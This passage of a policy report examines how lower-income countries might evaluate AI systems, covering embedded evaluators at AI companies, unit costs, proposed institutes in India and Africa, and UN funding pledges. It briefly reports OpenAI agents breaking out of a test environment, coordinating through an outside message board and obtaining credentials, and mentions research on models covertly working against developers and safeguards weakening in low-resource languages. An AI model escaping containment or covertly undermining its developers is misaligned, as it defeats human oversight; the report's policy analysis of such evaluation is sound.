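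There is some evidence that inside access changes what evaluators conclude. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public version would have found it hard to make that case.

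### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face increased the pressure for more outside access. In September, Anthropic promised to have evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

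Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October with six METR staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

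| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
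| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal safety tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |

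Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

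Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can't publish what they learn in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

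Even the more generous arrangement leaves the public with little evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe the important redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement.

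Anthropic has compared its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for a government and has legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Payment is a further problem. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), which together is about 40 times what the Climate Technology Centre and Network received in five years.

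### Could a poorer state get in?

The agreements make it hard for an evaluator from Rwanda or Malawi to take part. The companies choose the organisations, can screen individuals and require much of the work to happen on their premises. An evaluator from either country would need an invitation, a visa and months away from home. Yet working on one of these teams would be an excellent way to gain tacit knowledge about testing frontier models. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support outside evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding and access. Poorer states could ask for places under any such scheme.

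No lower-income state appears to have a legal right to this kind of access. In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Kenya could pass a similar law, though its market gives it much less leverage.

Evaluators in poorer countries have trouble getting access even to systems that their own governments use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records, but could not get access, so it published its methods and human rights findings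 instead.

Two of their other cases went better. After campaigners brought a constitutional challenge in Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine the city's facial recognition system. The experts found that officials had used it to look up more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list it was meant for. In Brazil, the Inter-American Development Bank had the money and standing to ask for an audit of Robot Laura, a tool that predicts when hospital patients will get worse, and it commissioned one.

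Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that funders should make independent evaluation a condition of their support. They argue that the gap is fundamentally a lack of funding and that capacity follows once somebody pays for evaluations. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit. Even with funding, evaluators need time to gain experience. Still, a funder's condition may be the most practical way for a poor state to get access, because it works before the tool is in use and needs no new law. In the programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, the Gates Foundation could ask OpenAI to let the health ministries' evaluators test each new version before clinics switch to it.

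### Why companies say no

Private ownership was already the standard defence in the TRIPS debates, and AI companies add two more specific reasons for limiting access, one of which is security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit with AI companies. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator with a tenth of METR's budget would be easier to attack.

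Careful procedures can reduce this risk. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, lets only the people on an evaluation see the model's answers, and keeps a separate secret copy of its code for each one (METR, 2026). Any competent team could copy these habits cheaply. A company can also keep the model on its own machines and let evaluators use it there, as OpenAI does with Transluce. So security is a good reason not to send a small foreign institute an unreleased model's weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse it a supervised visit.

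The other reason is commercial confidentiality. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, and publishing them might also speed up a race that many people in the field want to slow down. The argument is much less convincing for test results, because a competitor would learn little from hearing that a model gives bad advice about malaria in Kirundi.

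Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, questions how much private access can settle in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts because everyone agrees on how to keep accounts. Without such agreement, an evaluator who has seen secret evidence can offer only a judgement, which other researchers cannot examine or build on. Her argument matters more to Malawi than to Britain because Britain has its own testers.

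### Open-weight models

A team that downloads a model's weights needs no further consent from its developer. It can question the model as often as it likes, study its internal workings, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. It can also keep a copy, so another team can repeat a test years later. The developer of a closed model may change or withdraw it halfway through a study.

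These results apply directly to any clinic that uses the same model. They are also an early look at wider risks, because open models have followed the best closed ones fairly closely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model earlier in 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek had a reason to understate the gap. In late 2026 the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months, and companies have stronger models they have not released.

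A ministry that wants to know what kinds of fraud or bad advice to expect can tolerate a lag of a few months, but that is too long for a government that wants to influence whether a dangerous model is released. An open model also cannot stand in for a particular closed one, because two models of similar ability may behave quite differently in a language such as Kinyarwanda.

The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on the model's size. Meditron's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, so the Rwandan team spread the model over two processors. The largest open models have a trillion parameters or more. At one byte each, a trillion parameters need 1,000 gigabytes, plus some working memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 processors have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which is just about enough. Cassava's planned installation in Kenya would be more than enough, if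 evaluators can get time on it.

The software for this work is free, including the best-known package, Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of questions, instructions for how the model should work through them, and a method for scoring the answers. A team can run the same test on a model it reaches through a paid interface or on one running on its own machines, and has to change little more than the model's name. When testing agents, Inspect can run the model's commands in a sealed-off environment to prevent damage. It also comes with a large library of tests written by others.

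A competent programmer can learn to use Inspect in a few days. However, Inspect does not check the quality of the test questions, and most of the ready-made tests are in English.

### What a unit of ten would cost

Suppose a government sets up a unit of ten people to test AI tools for its health service. Four times a year, the unit puts 500 questions to each of five models in two languages, which produces 20,000 answers a year. The prices for grading and model use come from the Rwandan and Kenyan studies, and the other prices are assumptions.

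| Yearly item | Calculation | Cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 people at $30,000 | $300,000 | Assumed |
| Expert graders | 20,000 answers at $9.17 | $183,400 | Rwandan study |
| Use of models, question-and-answer tests | 40 sets of answers at $8.68 | $350 | Kenyan study |
| Use of models, agent tests | Allowance | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Rented processors | 8 processors for 1,000 hours at $4 an hour | $32,000 | Assumed |
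| New questions, with translation | 1,000 questions at $15 | $15,000 | Assumed |
| Office, security and travel | Allowance | $100,000 | Assumed |
| **Total** | | **about $681,000** | |

Staff and graders account for about 70% of the total. Model use is only $350, so it would hardly matter if current models cost ten times as much. The cost of model use could matter more for agents, which may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and the allowance for them is little more than a guess. AI companies give METR free use of their models for its evaluations and research. A poor country's unit could ask for the same, though this would make it somewhat less independent.

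Salaries are the most important assumption. People who can do this work can often work remotely for foreign companies, so $30,000 may be too little to keep them. At the African Medicines Agency's annualised rate of about $264,000 per post, the unit would cost about $3 million a year. An African government that wants its own evaluators would be wise to hire them on national terms, with a supplement, rather than on an international organisation's terms.

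AI graders could reduce the cost of grading, the second-largest expense. If an AI model graded all the answers at 12 cents each and doctors checked only a fifth of them, grading would cost about $39,000 instead of $183,400. But AI graders often differed from the Rwandan doctors, so for now the unit would do better to save money by testing fewer models.

The British institute's $65 million for 2025 is about 95 times what this unit would need, but the British institute tests for cyberattacks and weapons and this unit would not. METR may be a better comparison for frontier work. In late 2025 it said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of research (METR, 2025). Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the institutes in the Network at $10 million, but they cite no source. The average would be higher than that even if only the British and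 American institutes had budgets.

A government is more likely to struggle with the length of the commitment than with the size of the bill, because every item in the table recurs each year. The Climate Technology Centre and Network will spend at most $300,000 on one request, which would fund the unit for just over five months. India's initial $2 million for AI trust and safety would fund it for almost three years. The ozone fund's grants to national offices have continued for decades, but on average they would cover less than a sixth of this unit's costs.

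### How quickly tests go out of date

Part of the money goes on replacing tests, because a capability test becomes useless once models can complete all of it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Four months later, METR could no longer find the limits of Mythos 5 with its hardest tasks, and said it would have to develop more hard ones. A unit of ten that tried to keep up would probably spend most of its time writing tasks and still fall behind.

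Tests of everyday use should last longer because the questions people ask, such as what a mother in a Rwandan village asks about a feverish child, change little from year to year. If every model eventually answers them well, that is itself useful for the ministry to know. But the best models in the Rwandan study already scored close to full marks, so the easier questions will soon fail to distinguish between good models.

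The budget therefore includes 1,000 new questions a year, enough to replace the whole set twice. In Rwanda, nurses rejected about a fifth of the cases that health workers recorded, so the unit would have to collect nearly 1,300 to keep 1,000. As long as it kept testing, the unit would need people who know how to collect and check cases. If those people left, the ministry would still have the questions and the software, but within a year or two it might have nobody who could tell whether a high score was still meaningful.

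## Plans for evaluation bodies in Africa, India and the wider Global South

People who test AI models over many years need an employer that will outlast a single grant. India's government announced a national AI safety institute in early 2025. A year later, research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched a joint network. A group of mostly African researchers has also proposed an institute for the whole of Africa. Only the Indian institute has a government budget, and Indian officials disagree about whether it exists yet. Researchers in India and elsewhere have built useful tests without waiting for any of these bodies.

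### What exists and what is still a plan

| | India's institute | Global South network | African institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Announced in early 2025 | Launched in February 2026 | Proposed in 2025 |
| Host | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Five founding organisations | None named |
| Money | Part of the mission's budget | No budget in its launch plans | No budget proposed |
| Staff | No figure in its call for partners | Its members' own staff | No figure proposed |
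| Access to models | No special access in its mandate | No special access in its launch plans | Hopes to get computing power for frontier tests |
| Tests | 13 research projects | Five projects planned | Test sets planned for over 25 languages |

The IndiaAI Mission chose to organise its AI safety institute as a hub with many partners rather than as one large laboratory, according to NeGD (2025), a division of India's IT ministry. According to IndiaAI's call for partners, which closed in July 2025, each university, company or other partner is to set up a "cell", and the hub divides the work among the cells. The institute's tasks are to develop tests and tools suited to India, write guidelines and train people. Its mandate does not include the power to demand a model from a developer or to stop anyone from using one.

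The government has given conflicting accounts of whether the institute has been established. IndiaAI's call describes it as established. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed it among the bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing. A month later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already operating. In October, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, spoke of funding more safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). So far, the institute is probably mostly a set of research grants under one name.

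India's AI mission had picked eight projects for grants when it announced the institute, and it chose five more in October 2025 from over 400 proposals, according to Press Information Bureau (2025). The initial $2 million for trust and safety was less than 0.2% of the mission's total budget, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard put at about $1.25 billion. The government has since halved the mission's yearly allocation to 10 billion rupees for 2026–27, according to telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay*.

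India has gained access to one restricted frontier model, though not for its institute. The national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, is using Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in software, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. India had sought this kind of access through talks with the United States. In July an official estimated that India could do 60 to 70% of its cybersecurity testing with models it already had, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). CERT-In is using Mythos rather than evaluating it, but its staff will still learn a good deal about what the model can do, so the institute would benefit from borrowing some of them.

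The Global South AI Safety Research Network is a civil society initiative whose founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance, whose researchers also led the African proposal. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that the founders used the name Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the launch. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own institutes soon, and that local organisations notice problems that laboratory tests miss.

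The network's first-year projects are multilingual test sets, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help clinicians. The purchasing guidance may be the most useful, because a ministry does not need a new law to refuse to buy a tool that fails a test.

The network has ties to the Indian government and Microsoft, so it is less independent than the term "civil society project" might suggest. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said at the launch that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier. Another founder, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, organises events with the mission, as Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) shows. Microsoft promised infrastructure and data. These ties need not bias any test, but they could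 make it awkward to publish a bad result about a Microsoft product or a model that the Indian government supports.

The proposed African institute has apparently made the least progress. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it test locally developed models, study risks in the region, advise governments and eventually evaluate frontier models. The emphasis on local models is odd, since Africans mostly use foreign ones. In July 2026, Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa was still arguing in Tech Policy Press for a regional institute under the African Union.

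The institute would have little to build on in most countries. Segun and colleagues cite an index showing evidence of work on AI safety and reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The index uses data collected between 2021 and 2023, so the number is probably higher now.

### Tests that researchers have already built

Indian researchers have built a bias test that covers caste. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, was therefore too harsh when he complained in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard test that others can reuse.

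The starting point was BBQ, an American test for bias in AI models. A typical question describes two people, perhaps an old man and a young one, and asks which of them did something discreditable. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the right response is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the old man is biased. BBQ tests for bias in nine categories, including age, race and religion, but not caste.

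Dias describes how local evaluators adapted it:

1. They went through the questions by hand, removing, changing and adding some.
2. Annotators checked that the questions made sense in India.
3. The evaluators translated them into seven Indian languages by machine.
4. Human translators checked the results.
5. The evaluators devised new ways to calculate the scores.

They could test models only after that, using another AI model to mark the answers. AI graders in the Rwandan study were poor at noticing bias, but they are probably more reliable here because each question has a fixed right answer. BBQ has no questions about caste, so a foreign evaluator could have translated it flawlessly into Hindi and declared a model fair without testing it for caste bias.

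Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three studies in which other Indian researchers tested commercial services that analyse faces or transcribe speech. One compared four face-analysis services. All three adapted *Gender Shades*, a 2018 American study that compared how well face-analysis services worked on people of different sexes and skin colours. Services that did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

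The speech study also found that errors in its reference transcripts could distort the results. If a transcriber mishears a word because of the speaker's accent, the software loses marks for getting that word right. A foreign team that hired transcribers unfamiliar with Indian accents could easily mistake the transcribers' errors for the software's.

A third example needed no access to a model. LibTech India, a research group, compared delays and rejections by caste across tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment guarantee. The government makes these payments through its national identity system. That system is not an AI model in the usual sense, but the same method would work for an AI tool that screens benefit claims. The method needs only public payment records and knowledge of which groups to compare, so it avoids the refusal that stopped Amnesty International's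 audit in Telangana.

In health, the Rwandan and Kenyan studies are still the best examples of local testing. At the network's launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation illustrated why local questions matter with a phrase that speakers of some African languages use when a pregnant woman's waters break. It translates literally as "thrown away water", and a model that takes it literally could miss an emergency. A test translated from an English textbook might well use the formal medical term, so the model would pass. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has found systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", according to Tech Policy Press.

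### Which risks should a poor country test for?

Orembo distinguishes risks from a model's capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, from risks that arise when an institution uses a system. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a country with weak courts, little data protection and languages the developer never tested. Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and argue that AI safety institutes have no tools for examining systems already in use.

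There is good evidence that some deployed systems do harm. Researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, and the public knows almost nothing about how well they work. One national system scored 3.9 million children for risk of abuse or neglect, using 280 pieces of information about each. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, found that the system in practice detected poverty. A test designed for frontier models would not have found this, because the system is not a frontier model and the fault lay in the data and in what the system predicted.

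The criticism of the institutes is somewhat exaggerated, since the Network that Kenya belongs to has tested for everyday risks by checking whether agents leak patient records or help with fraud in Kiswahili. A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how common serious harm is. Fewer than 20 audits and assessments have been published in ten years, and auditors probably choose systems that already look suspicious.

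*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposed that researchers from developing countries lead a review of the harms and benefits of AI in use. Such a review would be useful, but it can only collect existing evidence, so more audits are still needed, preferably of systems chosen at random.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries can't afford to ignore the frontier. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They list six dangers:

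- lost jobs and income
- deadlier wars
- lasting dictatorship
- mass manipulation
- the decline of local cultures
- systems that escape human control, possibly with catastrophic results

The economic argument from Segun and colleagues shows why testing only the systems in local use is not enough. Many poor countries compete through cheap labour. If AI does the same work more cheaply, companies in rich countries will stop sending that work abroad, and most of the profits will go to the countries that develop the AI. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association that Segun and colleagues cite. Many of them could lose their jobs because of a model that nobody in Kenya uses, and the Kenyan government couldn't prevent this by refusing to buy the model.

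The risk of losing control of AI is no longer purely theoretical. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that, in an attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and gained access to credentials. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour in September 2026.

The Indian government seems to have changed its mind at about that time. On 21 September, Business Standard reported the IT ministry's position under the headline *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). A month later, the minister said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He had promised a consultation paper by early November, but it was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan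 Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Abungu and colleagues are right that frontier AI concerns every country, but that doesn't mean every country should test frontier models. No test of a model can measure how many Kenyans will lose their jobs, since that depends on wages, trade and what companies decide. Testers can look for dangerous capabilities or attempts to escape control, but Kenya could rely on British tests for these.

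Britain can't decide for Kenya how much risk is acceptable. To have a say in that, Kenya needs access to the results, someone who understands them and a part in the discussion, but it doesn't need its own frontier laboratory. Abungu and colleagues mainly ask poorer countries to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop AI.

The two camps also overlap. Cecil Abungu co-authored the African institute proposal, which covers both kinds of risk. The conflict is mostly over money, and a unit of ten people has to prioritize. It should probably spend most of its time on local systems and languages, because nobody else will test them, and have one or two people follow frontier results.

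It could also test whether safeguards against dangerous requests hold in local languages, as the Network's chat test did in Kiswahili. British and American evaluators need local speakers for this work, so a small country has something to offer in return for access.

### National, shared or spread across universities

India is large enough to justify a national institute, and its 400 proposals suggest that it has plenty of researchers. Most African states have far fewer researchers. They could share an evaluator, but the savings would depend heavily on salaries.

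Suppose five countries each need tests in two languages, and no two countries share a language. Five national units, each on the earlier budget of about $681,000, would cost $3.4 million a year. A shared unit would still need local questions and graders for all ten languages, but the countries could share processors and offices, and the unit might need only 20 staff instead of 50.

| Arrangement | Staff | Other costs | Total per year |
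|---|---|---|---|
| Five national units of ten people | $1.5 million | $1.9 million | $3.4 million |
| One shared unit of 20, on national pay | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| One shared unit of 20, at the African Medicines Agency's cost per post | $5.3 million | $1.2 million | $6.5 million |

Sharing a regional institute would nearly halve the cost of five separate units if staff received national pay, and would save more if the countries had a language in common. If staff were employed on an international organisation's terms, the institute would cost almost twice as much as the five units. It would probably also take time to set up, since six years passed between the African Medicines Agency's treaty and its opening.

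However, a shared evaluator would have more bargaining power. Segun and colleagues suggest that an annual African Union forum could negotiate with AI companies on behalf of all its members.

Universities can start sooner because they already have staff, buildings and some independence from ministers. In Chile, the university laboratory GobLab has worked with public bodies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen systems they use. But academics build careers on new papers, and few want to repeat last year's test on this year's model. India's hub could address this by paying its cells specifically for repeat tests. In a country with only one or two suitable universities, a network would differ little from a small national institute.

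The cheapest option is to rely on foreign results, as medicines regulators often do, and add local checks. This is the realistic choice for now for a country like Burundi, which would still need a few people to read the reports and run tests in Kirundi.

None of these designs settles who can act on a bad result. Two Indian specialists gave Business Standard different answers in September 2026. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured wanted a regulator that could demand tests and delay a model's release. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would regulate how models are used in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance, but keep rules for the models themselves voluntary at least until an Indian company trains a frontier model.

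Mangalwedhe's approach suits a poorer country better because the country's government can order a local bank to stop using an AI tool but can't delay a model's release in California. Under this approach, the evaluator could be a university or a regional body, as long as the country's existing regulators and purchasing offices had to consider its findings.

Most lower-income African states would probably do best to begin with a small university team and local graders, and to share test questions with neighbours who speak the same language. A regional institute could grow out of that work later. If governments wait for the institute, they may have no tests for several years.

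### When the government controls the evaluator

A government can misuse its evaluator by hiding results or by turning its tools against citizens. Hiding results is easy and seldom makes news. Eticas has completed three full audits of public or clinical systems in Latin America, and only the one on the Brazilian hospital tool Robot Laura has been published. Another, on a child-welfare system, was finished in March 2020, but its findings were not public until Galdon Clavell and Magaard described them in 2026 without naming the country. An institute inside a ministry would face the same pressure to withhold every unwelcome report.

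India's institute has a conflict of interest because its parent, the IndiaAI Mission, exists partly to strengthen India's position in AI. The government may also ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models over foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). An institute under the mission would find it easier to publish faults in an American model than in an Indian one that the government had just recommended. But Dias found that fear of a diplomatic backlash can discourage states from scrutinising foreign products.

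The more serious danger is that governments that already watch their opponents will turn these tools against citizens. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, and that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for the means to delete posts it disliked. Yet the plan Segun and colleagues propose includes a system to scan social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and inflammatory stories in African languages. They intend it to prevent violence, but a government could use it to find critics as easily as hate speech. It would be safer to keep such monitoring out of an evaluation institute.

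Hosting the evaluator at a university or regional body would help, because no single minister could then dismiss its staff. However, a regional body that answers to governments may be reluctant to embarrass any of them. The other main protection is publication. The law could require the evaluator to publish every result within, say, 90 days, except details that would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. A government could still avoid embarrassment by never ordering a test, so the evaluator also needs the right to choose some of the systems it examines, including the government's own.

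## Promises of AI capacity-building at the United Nations and the 2026 India summit

An evaluation unit of ten people would cost about $681,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the sums officials now propose for AI in poorer countries. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, wants a $3 billion fund. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), the African Development Bank and their partners hope to raise up to $10 billion for Africa. Most of this money has not been raised yet, and the plans are mainly for computing power, training and wider use of AI rather than testing it.

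| Promise | Who made it | Key words | Money or other help | Testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members | They "request" ideas for "voluntary" finance | None | Not in the passage on finance |
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Guterres, in a speech | A call for a global fund | $3 billion sought | Not among the main needs he listed |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development, February 2026 | Italy, UNDP and partners | "Anticipates mobilizing" up to $10 billion | 1.5 million hours of processor time | None |
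| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Two co-chairs, in their own summary | Investment is "essential" | None | Not in the main points on capacity |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China | "Aims to bridge the AI divide" | 5,000 training places over five years | Not among the main offers |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Participants in a summit in Barbados | A call to invest more | None | Guterres called for it at the summit |

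None of these promises obliges a government to pay anything or sets aside a share for evaluation. Only Italy and China offer something an outsider could count, and probably almost none of it goes to testing models.

### What governments have agreed to

According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, governments used the Global Digital Compact, a set of goals for digital technology, to ask the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. He submitted a report in July 2025, and the UN lists the milestone as completed, although a report does not by itself bring any country money. This request is weaker than even the TRIPS duty, which obliges governments to offer incentives.

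The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both listed in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). One concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and the other concerns cooperation on capacity-building. The United States led the resolution on trustworthy AI, and more than 120 countries backed it, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Both resolutions are recommendations, so a government can support them without changing its budget.

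In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a "Group of Friends" at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. More than 80 other countries attended its first meeting, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Few governments seem to dispute that poorer countries need help, but agreeing on this did not commit them to providing it.

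The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. It ended with a summary by the co-chairs, a format that the United Nations says lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. That probably helped attendance, but it also meant that governments could not adopt a plan. They could at most discuss ideas like those in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), which in January had proposed a common framework for testing frontier models and a voluntary trust fund for infrastructure.

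In their summary, the co-chairs wrote that countries should build "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This is roughly the difference between being able to use a tool unaided and merely having it. The capacities they listed were infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions. They did not name safety evaluation, but evaluators could fit under skills and institutions if a government asked for them.

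Governments may not ask for evaluation capacity. Most of those that sent written submissions to the Dialogue put capacity-building first, while most civil society groups, academics and companies put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. Evaluation capacity belongs under both headings, which may be one reason it gets so little attention under either.

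It will also be hard to check whether the promises are kept. The UN's online hub for the Dialogue displays more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. The UN screens these entries, but organisations submit them themselves, just as governments submit their own TRIPS reports. The next formal opportunity to assess progress is a review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

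Two events in November 2026 brought evaluation further into the discussion. One was the publication of a brief on capacity-building by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The panel found that safeguards are easier to get around in some languages with little training data, and that test sets made with native speakers let countries check models for themselves. It also warned that counts of processors and trainees are an incomplete measure of capacity. The panel has no money to give, but a health ministry could cite its brief when applying for a grant.

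Three days later, at the summit in Bridgetown, Guterres called for "credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems", in the words of Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants' most concrete proposal, however, was for regional pools of graphics processors. Political interest is growing. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

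### Processor time and training places

Italy's programme is the most concrete of the bilateral ones. The Italian government launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which UNDP helps to run, in Rome in June 2025 as part of its wider plan for Africa. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, the hub and Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, announced 1.5 million hours of processor time for 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft also contributed credits.

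The Italian offer averages about 11,500 processor hours per innovator. The evaluation unit in the earlier budget would use 8,000 hours a year, a little over half a percent of the whole offer. At the $4 an hour assumed in that budget, the offer is worth about $6 million. But processors made up less than 5% of the unit's costs, and most of the rest was for staff and graders, whom Italy is not offering to pay.

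The other announcements in Nairobi were also about building and using AI. They included a €50 million investment fund, a partnership on crop data, and cybersecurity help for startups, which was the closest to oversight. Philip Thigo, who represents Kenya in the Network of government evaluators, spoke at the forum about moving beyond aid to jointly creating "future economic capability". He was there to attract investment, and an official with both jobs may find it awkward to publicise bad test results about an investor's product.

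The plan to raise $10 billion also began in Nairobi. The partners expect it to create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. In October 2026, a UNDP delegation visited the African Development Bank in Abidjan to move the plan "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the plan will start with five countries. The $10 billion is a target for what governments, banks and companies might eventually commit, so it should not be added to the donated processor time.

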